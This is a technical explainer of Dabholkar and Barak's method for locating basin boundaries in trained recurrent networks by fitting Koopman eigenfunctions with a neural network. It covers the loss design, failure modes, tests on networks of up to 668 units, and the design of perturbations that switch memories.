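The fits to text and heartbeats used recorded states and linear observables, so they could not trace a curved boundary. With an artificial network, we can also evaluate the update at any hidden state. Dabholkar and Barak use this to fit an eigenfunction with positive λ that is zero on the separatrix and nonzero on both sides, as x/√|1 − x²| is for dx/dt = x − x³. They represent the function with a second neural network and train it to satisfy the eigenfunction equation. Many solutions to this equation don't locate the boundary, and much of the method is designed to avoid them.

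### Why the function is zero on the boundary

Rearranging the definition of an eigenfunction gives

ψ(h(0)) = exp(−λt) ψ(h(t)).

A state on the separatrix typically moves towards a saddle. If ψ is finite at the saddle, the right-hand side goes to zero as t grows, so ψ(h(0)) must be zero. A state off the separatrix moves to an attractor, where ψ can be infinite, so ψ(h(0)) can be nonzero. The argument also works when states on the separatrix approach a cycle instead of a saddle.

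Dabholkar and Barak motivate the choice of an eigenfunction through settling times. The inverse of the time a state takes to come close to an attractor also goes to zero at the separatrix, but an eigenfunction obeys an equation that we can check at each state.

### Stability boundaries in control theory

Control theorists had already linked eigenfunctions to basin boundaries. Mauroy and Mezić noted in 2014 that the stable manifold of a saddle is the set where all eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues have positive real part are zero. If the saddle has only one unstable direction, one principal eigenfunction is enough. *Evaluation of the Region of Attractions of Higher Dimensional Hyperbolic Systems* (2022) used eigenfunctions from extended DMD that stay constant along trajectories, and took the level set through the saddle as the boundary. This gives a reason to use the value at the saddle as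 the threshold when a smooth function is fitted to an eigenfunction that jumps at the boundary.

In *Spectral Koopman Method for Identifying Stability Boundary*, Umathe and Vaidya (2023) computed the eigenfunction with positive λ directly. They relied on a classical theorem that the boundary of a stable point's basin is the union of the stable manifolds of the fixed points on that boundary. The theorem requires that no eigenvalue at these fixed points has zero real part, that their stable and unstable manifolds cross at an angle wherever they meet, and that every trajectory on the boundary converges to a fixed point. Almost all systems satisfy the first two conditions. The third needs checking, and it fails if the boundary contains a cycle.

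To find the eigenfunction of one saddle, place the saddle at the origin and split the dynamics into a linear part and a remainder, f(h) = Ah + r(h). Let λu be the positive eigenvalue of A and w its left eigenvector. Umathe and Vaidya's formula is

φ(h) ≈ w·h + ∫₀ᵀ exp(−λu τ) w·r(h(τ)) dτ,

where h(τ) is the trajectory from h and T is a time at which it is close to the saddle. The derivative of exp(−λu τ) w·h(τ) is exactly the expression under the integral, so the right-hand side equals exp(−λu T) w·h(T). This is the limit formula for attractors again, except that the exponential factor now shrinks errors instead of magnifying them, because λu is positive.

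Most trajectories never come close to the saddle, so Umathe and Vaidya started from a small region around it and ran the system backwards to find states that lead there. They computed φ at sampled states, fitted a combination of chosen basis functions by least squares, and marked the states where the fitted function was nearly zero as the boundary. For a two-dimensional speed controller, they ran 500 states backwards for 10 time units and computed φ at 15,850 states. They also treated a four-dimensional power system with six saddles, each with one unstable direction. They predicted that this system could recover from a fault lasting up to 43.7 seconds, based on when the trajectory during the fault crossed their boundary. Direct simulation gave 43.8 seconds.

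The two main steps, finding the relevant saddles and then running the dynamics backwards, are both harder in a trained recurrent network. Umathe and Vaidya name finding the saddles as a challenge, and Sussillo and Barak's three-bit flip-flop network had 16 saddles with one unstable direction each. Running backwards is hard because directions that contract strongly in forward time expand just as strongly in reverse, and the network's update may have no inverse.

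### Training a neural network on the equation

Dabholkar and Barak's method needs neither the saddles nor backward runs. Its basic version has five steps:

1. Choose a value of λ above zero.
2. Represent ψ by a neural network that takes a hidden state and returns one number.
3. Draw a batch of hidden states and evaluate the velocity f at each.
4. Compute ∇ψ at the same states by automatic differentiation, the technique that software normally uses to compute gradients for training.
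5. Adjust the weights of ψ to reduce the mean squared residual, then return to step 3.

The residual loss is

L_PDE = E[(∇ψ(h)·f(h) − λψ(h))²],

where E is the average over the sampled states. The label PDE stands for partial differential equation. The recurrent network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

For most systems, they used a residual network with 20 layers of 400 units, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Training ran for 1,000 steps with 1,000 states each, so it evaluated f about a million times. On a machine with four older graphics cards, training took 1 to 5 minutes for two-dimensional systems and 5 minutes for a recurrent network of 64 units.

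Step 3 requires no trajectories. We could instead simulate the network from a grid of states and record where each one ends up, but states near the separatrix take longest to settle, and many trajectories pass through the same regions. Training on the equation avoids both problems, but it requires f throughout the sampled region, so recordings from a brain are not enough unless we first fit a model to them.

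Boundaries without fixed points are also within reach. Dabholkar and Barak constructed a system with

dr/dt = (r − 2) − (r − 2)³,  dθ/dt = 1,

which has stable cycles at r = 1 and r = 3 and an unstable cycle at r = 2 between them. Fixed-point analysis has nothing to find on this boundary, and it violates the third condition of the theorem that Umathe and Vaidya used. The eigenfunction equation still applies, with ψ zero on the whole circle r = 2.

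### Turning a GRU into a flow

The equation contains a velocity f, but a GRU updates in steps. With constant input, its update is

F(h) = z ⊙ h + (1 − z) ⊙ c,

where ⊙ multiplies vectors unit by unit. The update gate z lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state each unit keeps, and c is the candidate for the new state. Both depend on h. Subtracting h gives

F(h) − h = (1 − z) ⊙ (c − h).

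The step therefore has the form of one Euler step, the simplest numerical approximation of a differential equation, with f(h) = F(h) − h and a step length of 1. The same subtraction gives f for other recurrent networks.

The flow and the original network have the same fixed points, but their stability can differ. If the Jacobian of F has an eigenvalue μ, the Jacobian of f has the eigenvalue μ − 1. An eigenvalue of 1.1 gives a growth rate of 0.1 in the flow, close to the network's own rate, ln 1.1 = 0.095. But if μ = 0.9 + 0.5i, the network spirals away from the fixed point because the magnitude of μ is 1.03, while the flow spirals in because its eigenvalue, −0.1 + 0.5i, has a negative real part. The basin boundaries can also differ when the network's steps are large. We can avoid the conversion to a flow by training on the discrete equation, with residual ψ(F(h)) − μψ(h), or we can check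 the flow's boundary by running the original network from points on both sides of it. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, note that fewer methods exist for systems with discrete steps than for flows.

### The zero solution

The function ψ = 0 satisfies the equation everywhere. Even if training never reaches it, making any ψ ten times smaller divides L_PDE by 100, so the loss rewards shrinking. Dabholkar and Barak therefore divide by a second loss, in which the two terms come from different states:

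L_shuffle = E[(∇ψ(h)·f(h) − λψ(h′))²],

L_ratio = L_PDE / L_shuffle.

Here h′ is an independent sample, obtained by shuffling the batch. Rescaling ψ multiplies both losses by the same factor, so their ratio does not change.

Expanding the squares shows what the ratio measures:

L_shuffle − L_PDE = 2 Cov(∇ψ·f, λψ).

The ratio is 1 if the two sides of the eigenfunction equation are uncorrelated across states, or if the function is a nonzero constant, because its gradient is then zero. The ratio is 0 only if the two sides are equal at every sampled state.

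### Collapse on a whole basin

Multiplying ψ by the indicator function of one basin gives an eigenfunction with the same λ that is zero throughout the other basin. Its residual is still zero, and so is the ratio.

Umathe and Vaidya's function does not have this problem, because the left eigenvector w fixes its slope at the saddle. Dabholkar and Barak have no such anchor, so they add a balance term:

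L_bal = (E[ψ])² / Var[ψ].

The balance term, L_bal, is zero when the positive and negative values of ψ cancel on average. Near the boundary in dx/dt = x − x³, the correct function with λ = 1 is approximately x. If we sample evenly on both sides, L_bal is 0 for x, 0.6 for the collapsed function that equals x on the right and 0 on the left, and 3 for |x|. The ratio loss is the same for all three. Dabholkar and Barak usually multiply the balance term by 0.05 so that it affects which function is selected without dominating the fit.

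The balance term depends on where the samples are. If they extend three times as far on one side of the boundary as on the other, a function linear on each side must be nine times as steep on the shorter side to have zero mean. This function is still an exact eigenfunction, but it bends sharply at the boundary, and a smooth network may instead shift its zero away from the boundary. Sampling around a known boundary point reduces the imbalance.

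With more than two memories, a zero mean does not rule out collapse. In a two-bit flip-flop, ψ could be positive on one basin, negative on another and zero on the remaining two.

### Functions that ignore a boundary

A simple model of a two-bit memory consists of two independent copies of the one-bit system:

dx/dt = x − x³,  dy/dt = y − y³.

It has attractors at (±1, ±1), and the boundaries between their basins are the lines x = 0 and y = 0. Let A(x) = x/√|1 − x²| and B(y) = y/√|1 − y²|, each an eigenfunction with λ = 1. To find more, Dabholkar and Barak substitute ψ = X(x)Y(y) into the eigenfunction equation and divide by ψ. One of the resulting terms depends only on x and the other only on y, yet they always add up to 1, so each must be constant. Ignoring signs, this gives

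ψ = A(x)ᵃ B(y)¹⁻ᵃ

for any real number a. (They write μ for the exponent.) When a = ½, the function is zero on both lines. When a = 1, it is just A(x), which misses the boundary at y = 0 completely. The earlier argument that ψ must be zero does not apply there, because states on the line y = 0 move towards the saddles at (±1, 0), where A is infinite.

Sums of these functions can be worse than products. A(x) + B(y) is also an eigenfunction with λ = 1, since the Koopman operator is linear. Between the attractors, it is zero on the line y = −x, which isn't a basin boundary. The states (0.5, −0.4) and (0.5, −0.6) both settle at (1, −1), but the function is 0.14 at the first and −0.17 at the second. The sum is an exact eigenfunction and its average is zero by symmetry, so neither the residual nor the balance term detects the error. Positive λ and a perfect fit are therefore not enough to identify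 a separatrix.

Dabholkar and Barak observed both kinds of failure in a two-unit GRU trained on the two-bit flip-flop. They fitted several networks from different random starting weights, with one sampling distribution and no balance term. Some of the fitted functions were zero on whole basins, and others captured only one of the two boundaries.

### Binary search and local sampling

Their remedy is to sample around points that are already known to be on a boundary. Finding these points takes two attractors and repeated simulation:

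1. Draw a straight line between the two attractors and start the recurrent network at its midpoint.
2. See which attractor the network reaches.
3. Keep the half of the line whose ends lead to different attractors, and repeat from its midpoint.

Twenty runs shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. In the asymmetric example dx/dt = −(x + 1)x(x − 3), the run from the first midpoint, 1, ends at the attractor at 3, so the interval shrinks to [−1, 1]. Its midpoint, 0, happens to be exactly the separatrix.

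Later runs take longer because they start closer to the boundary. A state that starts a million times closer needs about ln(10⁶)/λu ≈ 14/λu extra time units to leave, or about 140 if λu is 0.1. This is practical for a few points, but not for mapping a surface in 64 dimensions.

Around each point, Dabholkar and Barak draw states from Gaussian distributions of several widths, so that the samples cover both fine detail and the wider shape. In a network of N units, a Gaussian sample with standard deviation σ in each direction typically lies about σ√N from the centre, which is 8σ for 64 units. A single width would therefore place nearly all samples at a similar distance. The total loss adds up the ratio and balance terms for each distribution:

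L_total = Σⱼ (L_ratio,ⱼ + 0.05 L_bal,ⱼ).

The two-bit model shows why local sampling helps. Searching between (1, 1) and (1, −1) leads to the point (1, 0). Near it, A is infinite along the line x = 1, while B is smooth and changes sign at the boundary. A smooth network can fit B much more easily than A or A + B. Searching between (1, 1) and (−1, 1) favours A in the same way. But searching between the diagonal memories (1, 1) and (−1, −1) leads to the origin, where the two boundaries cross. A, B and A + B are all smooth there, so sampling close to it doesn't favour the correct functions.

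Each fitted function may capture only part of the boundary, so Dabholkar and Barak train k of them and combine them in a geometric mean:

ψ_combined = (ψ₁ψ₂ ⋯ ψₖ)^(1/k).

The combined function has the same λ and is zero wherever any of its factors is zero, including at a factor's false zeros. For A and B it is √|AB|, where the absolute value keeps the root real, and it is zero on both lines. The separate functions are still useful because the signs of A and B together identify which of the four memories a state will reach, and √|AB| discards those signs.

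### Choosing λ

In theory, any positive λ gives the same boundary, because raising ψ to a power changes its eigenvalue but does not move its zeros. In practice, λ controls the shape of ψ near the boundary and therefore how easily a neural network can represent ψ.

Near a saddle with a single unstable rate λu, the principal eigenfunction is approximately w·(h − h*), which is proportional to the distance d from the boundary. To obtain an eigenfunction with a different λ, we raise it to the power λ/λu, so

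|ψ| ∝ d^(λ/λu).

If we scale ψ to be 1 at d = 1 and extend this formula that far, we get:

| λ/λu | Shape at the boundary | \|ψ\| at d = 0.01 | d at which \|ψ\| = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | cusp with infinite slope | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | straight crossing | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | flat | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 3 | flatter | 0.000001 | 0.22 |

When λ is too large, ψ is nearly zero in a wide band around the boundary, so an error of 0.01 in ψ could shift its zero by 0.1 or more. When λ is small, ψ has a cusp with infinite slope at the boundary. A smooth network rounds off this cusp, which limits the precision that the steep slope might otherwise give. This dependence on λ is one reason why a low loss does not necessarily mean an accurate boundary, and Dabholkar and Barak give no theoretical guarantee that it does.

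They tuned λ because they found that it affects how quickly training converges. They used 1 for the one- and two-dimensional systems, 0.2 for a three-unit GRU and 0.1 for the 64-unit network. In dx/dt = x − x³ and in the system with two stable cycles, the growth rate at the boundary is 1, so λ = 1 makes ψ linear where it crosses the boundary. If we know a saddle of a trained network, we can compute λu from its Jacobian and use it as a natural first choice for λ. A network with several saddles may have no single best value. If two saddles have growth rates of 0.1 and 0.4, for example, λ = 0.2 makes ψ flat at the first and gives it a cusp at the second.

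### Squashed eigenfunctions

The infinities at the attractors are another difficulty, because a standard neural network has finite outputs. In the UniReps explanation of the method, Dabholkar and Barak replace the eigenfunction, now written φ, with a squashed version:

ψ = φ/√(1 + φ²).

When φ is zero, so is ψ, and when φ goes to plus or minus infinity, ψ goes to 1 or −1. The chain rule gives the equation that ψ obeys. The derivative of φ/√(1 + φ²) with respect to φ is (1 + φ²)^(−3/2), and dφ/dt = λφ, so

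dψ/dt = λφ/(1 + φ²)^(3/2).

We also have 1 − ψ² = 1/(1 + φ²), and therefore

ψ − ψ³ = ψ(1 − ψ²) = φ/(1 + φ²)^(3/2).

Comparing the two results gives

dψ/dt = λ(ψ − ψ³).

The inverse transformation, φ = ψ/√(1 − ψ²), turns solutions with values between −1 and 1 back into eigenfunctions. Dabholkar and Barak call their derivation non-rigorous because they ignore whether the functions are defined everywhere. For training, they replace λψ with λ(ψ − ψ³) in both the residual and the shuffled loss.

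The effect is easiest to see in dx/dt = x − x³. Between the attractors, φ = x/√(1 − x²) becomes ψ = x, so the neural network has to learn a straight line instead of a function that diverges at both attractors. Liu and colleagues' theorem shows that a continuous linear model cannot distinguish several attractors, but it does not apply here because the equation for ψ is nonlinear. A continuous ψ can therefore have different values at the two attractors.

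Squashing introduces some new ambiguities. The constants 1 and −1 now satisfy the equation, and the balance term has to exclude them. The scale of φ also affects the shape of ψ. Multiplying φ by a constant c in the same example gives

ψ = cx/√(1 − x² + c²x²),

which is an exact solution for every c. With c = 10, ψ already reaches 0.71 at x = 0.1, and as c grows, ψ approaches a step. The zero stays at x = 0 in every case.

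ψ can still be difficult to fit near the attractors. If states approach an attractor at rate λs, the gap between |ψ| and 1 scales as the distance to the attractor raised to the power 2λ/λs. In the example, where λ = 1 and λs = 2, the gap is linear in the distance. When λs is more than twice λ, ψ has a cusp at the attractor, although its value remains finite.

The squashed form assumes a two-way choice. Dabholkar and Barak compare a bistable system to a sandwich, with the attractors as the slices of bread and the separatrix as the cheese, and ψ measures the position from one slice to the other. Since f = 0 at any fixed point, a smooth ψ must satisfy ψ − ψ³ = 0 there, so its value can only be −1, 0 or 1. If ψ is 0 at an attractor, it is 0 on the entire basin. A useful ψ therefore assigns 1 or −1 to every memory, and must divide the memories into two groups when the network has more than two.

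The equation does not determine how an eigenfunction groups the memories. In the two-bit model, ψ = x separates them by their first bit. The smaller of x and y is also an exact solution between the attractors, except at a crease along the line x = y. It separates (1, 1) from the other three memories. Distinguishing all four memories requires at least two functions, such as x and y, and distinguishing eight requires at least three.

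## How accurately were basin boundaries found in trained networks?

Dabholkar and Barak compared the zeros of their fitted eigenfunctions with basin boundaries found by simulation. They report close agreement in trained networks of 2, 3, 64 and 668 units, but show it mostly in plots. Neither the first version of their paper, from May 2025, nor the UniReps article gives an average error. In the two larger networks, they tested only the part of the boundary between two known attractors.

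| System | Dimensions | Part of the boundary compared |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, one-bit flip-flop | 2 | the plotted region |
| GRU, two-bit flip-flop | 3 | the plotted region |
| Simple recurrent network, one-bit flip-flop | 64 | crossings on random curves between the memories |
| Network fitted to mouse recordings | 668 | crossings on random curves between the attractors |
| Two stable cycles | 2 | the known circle r = 2 |
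| Gut-microbiome model | 11 | a two-dimensional slice |

### Two and three units

For the two-unit GRU, Dabholkar and Barak plotted ψ over the plane of hidden states. The curve where ψ = 0 follows the boundary between trajectories that end at one memory and those that end at the other.

The three-unit GRU performed the two-bit flip-flop and had four stable fixed points. Two of the fitted functions were each zero on the boundary for a different direction, so their signs together can label the four memories, as the signs of A and B do in the two-bit model. This is a good result because both functions could have been zero on the same boundary, or on a false one like the zero line of A + B.

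We could easily measure this agreement by starting the network at several thousand random states and counting how often the two signs predict the memory it reaches. We would need to count states near the boundary separately, because they are too few to affect the overall count much. For example, if states are spread evenly over a range of width 2 and the fitted boundary is off by 0.02, only 1 percent of them end up on the wrong side.

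### Random curves through 64 dimensions

The boundary of a 64-unit network is a 63-dimensional surface, which no plot can show. Dabholkar and Barak instead tested where random curves cross it. They trained a simple recurrent network without gates on the one-bit flip-flop (an appendix to the paper calls it a GRU) and fitted ψ to samples centred on one boundary point. The test then had four steps:

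1. Draw a random smooth curve that starts at one memory and ends at the other.
2. Run the network from 100 points along the curve and record which memory each run reaches. The true crossing is where the outcome changes.
3. Evaluate ψ along the same curve and find where it is zero.
4. Compare the two positions, and repeat with other curves.

The curves are cubic Hermite curves, which are fixed by their two end points and the directions in which they leave and arrive. If a and b are the memories, the formula simplifies to

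H(α) = a + α(b − a) + α(1 − α)² ε₁ − α²(1 − α) ε₂,

where α runs from 0 to 1. The vectors ε₁ and ε₂ are random, with standard deviation σ in each of the 64 directions. Without them the curve is the straight line from a to b. Every curve has to cross the boundary at least once, since its ends are in different basins.

Dabholkar and Barak report strong agreement between the true and predicted values of α. With 100 points per curve, the simulations locate the true crossing to within about 0.01, or 1 percent of the distance between the memories when the curve is nearly straight.

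The test's difficulty depends on σ, which the paper doesn't give. Each curve is farthest from the straight line at its midpoint, where the displacement is (ε₁ − ε₂)/8. The length of this displacement is typically 1.4σ in 64 dimensions and 4.6σ in 668. Dabholkar and Barak sampled around a point on the straight line, so if σ is small, all the curves cross the boundary close to a point that was already known.

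The true crossings also need to vary, because if almost every curve crosses near α = 0.5, a flat surface halfway between the memories would match them as well as ψ does. The paper doesn't compare ψ with the flat boundary given by the Jacobian at the saddle. This would be the most useful comparison because it would show how much the nonlinear function adds.

The simulations integrate the differential equation dh/dt = f(h), so for a network that updates in discrete steps, they confirm only the basin boundary of the corresponding continuous-time flow.

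### A network fitted to mouse motor cortex

The largest network in the first version of the paper has 64 units, and the 668-unit test came later. Dabholkar and Barak added networks fitted to real neural data in the abstract of the version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and the UniReps article describes the test. The test uses the squashed eigenfunction, so its result supports that variant of the method.

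In earlier research, neuroscientists had trained the network to reproduce the activity of neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex of mice. The mice had learned to respond to optogenetic stimulation of another part of the cortex, a technique that uses light to activate genetically modified neurons. The description fits the models in *RNN ALM gating*, the code that Finkelstein, Fontolan and colleagues (2021) released for their study of attractors and decision-making.

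Dabholkar and Barak located the network's two attractors by simulation and drew random Hermite curves between them. This time they used binary search to find a true crossing on each curve, which is much more precise than checking 100 preset points. However, binary search finds only one crossing, and a curve can cross the boundary three times or more. They again report close agreement between the crossings and the zeros of ψ.

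This is the largest network tested, and the only one that someone else had trained for another purpose. But like the 64-unit network, it has only one pair of attractors. The largest trained network in which they report separating more than two memories has three units.

### The smallest push that changes the outcome

The fitted function can also be used to design a perturbation. Starting from a state x_base, Dabholkar and Barak look for the nearest state at which ψ is zero. They do this by minimising

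L(x) = |ψ(x)| + γ|x − x_base|²

with a standard optimiser that starts from random states around x_base. The first term pulls x to the boundary and the second keeps the push short.

The weight γ must be small enough for the minimum to lie on the boundary. For example, in dx/dt = x − x³ with x_base = 1, the squashed eigenfunction is ψ = x. With γ = 1, the minimum is at x = 0.5, only halfway to the boundary. With γ ≤ 0.5, it is exactly on the boundary, at x = 0. The push must then go slightly past this point, because a state exactly on the boundary moves to the saddle.

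A second variable shows why the best push need not point at the other attractor:

dx/dt = x − x³,  dy/dt = 2x − y.

The attractors are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the boundary is the line x = 0, because x evolves independently of y. From (1, 2), the boundary is 1 away straight to the left and √5 ≈ 2.24 away in the direction of the other attractor. A push of length 1.5 to the left therefore sends the state to the other attractor, but a push of the same length aimed directly at that attractor ends at (0.33, 0.66), and the state returns to (1, 2).

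Dabholkar and Barak found the same effect in the three-unit GRU. A push based on ψ moved the network to a different memory, while a push of equal size towards the desired memory failed. In the 64-unit network, they compared the distances from x_base to the boundary point found with ψ, the boundary point on the straight line to the other memory, and the boundary points on the Hermite curves. The point found with ψ was the closest. The ranking was the same in the 668-unit network.

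Finding a boundary point closer to x_base than those on the Hermite curves is the easier part, since there is no reason to expect a random boundary point to be close. A short distance also doesn't prove that the method worked. If ψ were wrongly zero inside the starting basin, the method would propose a very short push that leaves the network in the same basin, so each push needs a simulation to confirm the switch. Dabholkar and Barak describe their perturbation as the shortest valid one.

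With more than two memories, crossing the nearest boundary may lead to the wrong memory. In the two-bit model, the shortest push from (1, 1) flips one bit, and reaching (−1, −1) means crossing two boundaries.

### What the pushes establish about decisions

A push changes the hidden state directly, so a successful one is causal evidence that crossing this surface changes which attractor the network settles into, at least at constant input. It doesn't show that the network crosses the surface at that place when it makes a decision during the task, because the real inputs can push the state only in directions that the input weights allow. Sussillo and Barak's test on the three-bit flip-flop was closer to the task in this respect, because they scaled the network's own input pulse.

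Inferring the brain's boundaries from the network's is a larger step. Recordings constrain a fitted network only near the states that the animal's brain visited. Two networks that reproduce the same recordings can have different boundaries elsewhere, and the best push may lead into those regions. The network also includes only a small sample of the neurons in the area, and in the animal the unrecorded neurons would also respond to the stimulation.

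The pushes are also idealised. In their conference slides, Dabholkar and Barak describe them as instantaneous pulses to neurons of the experimenter's choice. Real stimulation lasts for some time and often affects many cells together. If only some of the neurons can be pushed, crossing the boundary takes a larger push or becomes impossible. In the two-variable example, no pulse to y alone can change the outcome. If the boundary of the 668-unit network were flat and its perpendicular direction involved all units equally, a push limited to 67 of them would have to be about 3.2 times as large as an unrestricted one.

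Dabholkar and Barak present the perturbations as a source of predictions for optogenetic experiments. One test would be to stimulate the pattern of neurons that ψ selects and, separately, an equally strong pattern that points toward the other attractor, then compare how often each changes the animal's choice.

### Two systems that are not neural networks

The system with stable cycles at r = 1 and r = 3 tests a boundary that contains no fixed points. Its exact eigenfunction is easy to find, because the radial equation is dx/dt = x − x³ with x = r − 2. This gives

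ψ = (r − 2)/√|1 − (r − 2)²|

with λ = 1. Dabholkar and Barak represented ψ with 300 Gaussian bumps instead of their usual deep network, and it recovered the boundary at r = 2. They also switched off the balance term. That makes sense for this shape, because the ring outside the boundary, from r = 2 to 3, has five thirds the area of the ring inside it. With evenly spread samples, the exact function would not average to zero.

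The gut-microbiome model describes the abundances of 11 groups of bacteria in mice that received antibiotics and became infected with *Clostridioides difficile*. Other researchers had fitted its equations to experimental data. The model has five stable fixed points, and Dabholkar and Barak studied the boundary between a healthy and a diseased one. They trained ψ in all 11 dimensions, using a larger network and 25 times as many samples as usual. Training took up to 20 minutes.

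Dabholkar and Barak then found that the zeros of ψ aligned well with the true boundary in the plane through the two fixed points and the origin, where a grid of simulations had already located it. This is evidence that the method also works on equations of a very different form, but the plane contains only a tiny part of the ten-dimensional boundary. The Hermite test would have covered more of it. For that test, they suggest discarding any curve along which an abundance becomes negative.

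### What has to be known beforehand

The sampling starts from attractors and boundary points already found by simulation, so the method extends a known boundary rather than discovering a new one. If the network has a third attractor that nobody has noticed, the samples may miss its boundary completely.

The preparation also grows with the number of memories. A three-bit flip-flop has 8 memories, which form 28 pairs, and an eight-bit flip-flop has 256, which form 32,640 pairs. Not every pair shares a boundary, and the line between two memories can pass through the basin of a third.

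Dabholkar and Barak also state that the method needs a complete description of the dynamics. For a brain or a gut, that description is a fitted model, and errors in the model cause errors in the estimated boundary. Dabholkar and Barak leave extending the method to recorded trajectories for future work.

### From residual to boundary error

Although no theorem guarantees that a low loss means an accurate boundary, the eigenfunction equation does give a partial bound. Let r(h) = ∇ψ(h)·f(h) − λψ(h) be the residual before squaring. Along any trajectory,

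exp(−λT) ψ(h(T)) = ψ(h(0)) + ∫₀ᵀ exp(−λt) r(h(t)) dt.

If the trajectory starts on the true separatrix and ψ stays bounded along it, the left-hand side goes to zero as T grows. If |r| is also at most ε along the whole trajectory, then

|ψ(h(0))| ≤ ε/λ.

Dividing |ψ| on the true boundary by the slope of ψ gives a rough distance to the fitted boundary. With λ = 0.1, ε = 0.001 and a slope of 0.5, |ψ| is at most 0.01 on the true boundary, so the fitted boundary is at most about 0.02 away.

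A low training loss doesn't guarantee a small ε, because the loss is an average over samples and few of them may be near these trajectories. The loss can also be high when the boundary is accurate, because f is zero at an attractor, so |r| equals λ|ψ|, which is large exactly where ψ should be large. Squashing removes this second problem. We could start the flow at boundary points found by binary search, follow it until it leaves the boundary, and report the largest residual along the way together with the slope of ψ.

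The bound doesn't exclude extra zeros, such as those of A + B in the two-bit model. Only simulations started on both sides of a fitted boundary can detect this error.

### Is it cheaper than simulation?

Dabholkar and Barak argue that solving the eigenfunction equation can be more efficient than simulation because it avoids long runs near the separatrix and, as a form of dynamic programming, reuses results for some states to compute others. They do not report a timed comparison.

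Against a grid of simulations, the argument is strong. Ten values for each variable of the microbiome model would require 100 billion starting states, while training ψ used 25 million samples. But binary search along curves doesn't need a grid either, and a rough count for the 64-unit network favours it:

- **One boundary point.** Suppose that the growth rate at the saddle is 0.1 per step. The kth run of a binary search then needs about 7k steps to leave the boundary, so 20 runs need about 1,500 steps, plus the time to settle. Each step uses 64² = 4,096 recurrent weights, which makes about 6 million multiplications.
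- **One training run.** The network that represents ψ has about 3 million weights, and training evaluates it at a million states. This makes 3 trillion multiplications, without counting the gradients.

The same amount of arithmetic would therefore yield roughly half a million boundary points. The ratio is less extreme for larger networks, whose steps require more arithmetic. Actual running times also depend on how well each computation runs in parallel.

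The advantage of ψ is that, as a trained function, it can classify a new state in one evaluation, and its gradient shows which way to push the state. A classifier trained on simulated outcomes would also provide both, without needing λ. Because its labels come from those outcomes, a false boundary like that of A + B would increase its training error. Dabholkar and Barak have published their method as a Python package, so it would be straightforward to compare it with such a classifier using the same amount of compute.

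## What changes when inputs drive the network?

Dabholkar and Barak's boundaries apply to a network with constant input. During a task the input changes, and an eigenfunction of the undriven network need not grow or decay exponentially. Suppose that the undriven network follows dh/dt = f(h) and that the input adds a term u(t) to the velocity. By the chain rule, an eigenfunction ψ of the undriven network then changes at the rate

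dψ/dt = λψ + ∇ψ(h)·u(t).

The first term alone would make ψ grow or decay exponentially. The second term is the effect of the input, which also depends on the state because the slope of ψ varies from state to state. This term is zero only where the input pushes the state along a level set of ψ.

Each constant input defines its own attractors, and therefore its own eigenfunctions. Mezić and colleagues call the set of Koopman operators for all constant input values the Koopman control family. For example, a constant cue indicating which of two stimuli to judge selects one operator from this family.

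### A bistable system with input

Adding an input u to the one-bit memory gives

dx/dt = x − x³ + u.

The fixed points are the solutions of x³ − x = u, and the rates are the values of 1 − 3x² there:

| u | Attractors | Boundary | Decay rates at the attractors | Growth rate at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 and 1 | 0 | 2 and 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.879 and 1.088 | −0.209 | 1.32 and 2.55 | 0.87 |
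| 0.5 | 1.191 | none | 3.26 | none |

The eigenfunctions change with the fixed points. For u = 0.2, the one that locates the boundary is

ψ = (x + 0.209) / (|x + 0.879|^0.66 |x − 1.088|^0.34), with λ = 0.87.

With an input of u = 0.2, the undriven eigenfunction, x/√|1 − x²|, predicts the wrong attractor for states between −0.209 and 0. At x = −0.1 it is negative, which correctly assigns the state to −1 when there is no input. With the input, the state instead moves right and settles at 1.088. The undriven eigenfunction passes through zero after about 0.7 time units, whereas an eigenfunction never changes sign along a trajectory of its own system.

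As u increases, the boundary and the left attractor move toward each other. They meet at x = −1/√3 ≈ −0.577 when u = 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385, and above this value only the right attractor remains. The rates at both points go to zero as they meet, so a fit at an input just below 0.385 would find a very slow eigenvalue. It would be slow because the left attractor is close to disappearing, not because the network has a durable memory.

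### What a pulse does

Suppose that the state is at −1 and a pulse of u = 0.5 arrives. There is no boundary during the pulse, and every state moves towards 1.191. When the pulse ends, the undriven system takes over, and the outcome depends on whether the state has passed 0. Reaching 0 takes

T = ∫ dx/(x − x³ + 0.5) ≈ 5.0 time units,

where the integral runs from −1 to 0. The state needs nearly 3 of these to get from −0.8 to −0.4, the region where the left attractor used to be. A pulse of 4.5 time units leaves the state at about −0.19, and it returns to −1.

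Whether a pulse switches the memory depends on both its strength and its total input. A pulse of u = 1 brings the state to 0 in about 1.4 time units, for a total input of about 1.4, compared with 2.5 for the weaker pulse. A pulse of u = 0.2 never switches the memory, however long it lasts, because the state stops at −0.879.

The undriven boundary is therefore the right one for predicting what a flip-flop network remembers after a pulse, if we know its state when the pulse ends. It is less useful for text, because each word selects a different autonomous system for a single step, and the network usually has no time to approach that system's attractors.

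### Three ways to include the input

The most direct way to handle inputs is to fit a separate set of eigenfunctions for each fixed input. This assumes that the input takes only a few values and that we can hold each one long enough to record transients. To predict a trial, we apply the corresponding maps in the order the inputs arrive. The eigenfunctions of one map are generally not eigenfunctions of the next, so we can't multiply eigenvalues to get the overall growth of ψ.

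Another way is to make the input part of the state. For constant inputs, Mezić and colleagues use the pair (h, u), where u stays fixed. Every function of u alone is then an eigenfunction with μ = 1, whether or not the network remembers anything. For changing inputs, Termehchi and colleagues describe an extended state that contains h and the entire sequence of present and future inputs. At each step, the network processes the first input and the sequence moves up by one. This system is exactly autonomous but infinite-dimensional, and its eigenfunctions can depend on inputs that have not yet arrived. For example, an eigenfunction that labels the final memory of a flip-flop depends on the entire sequence of later pulses.

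DMD with control is a practical approximation. It fits

h(t+1) ≈ A h(t) + B x(t)

by least squares. If G₀ and G₁ contain the recorded states before and after each step and X contains the inputs, the solution is [A B] = G₁ [G₀; X]⁺, where the semicolon stacks the two matrices. We can replace h with a longer list of observables, as in EDMD. If ξᵀ is a left eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, then φ = ξᵀh follows

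φ(t+1) ≈ μφ(t) + ξᵀB x(t).

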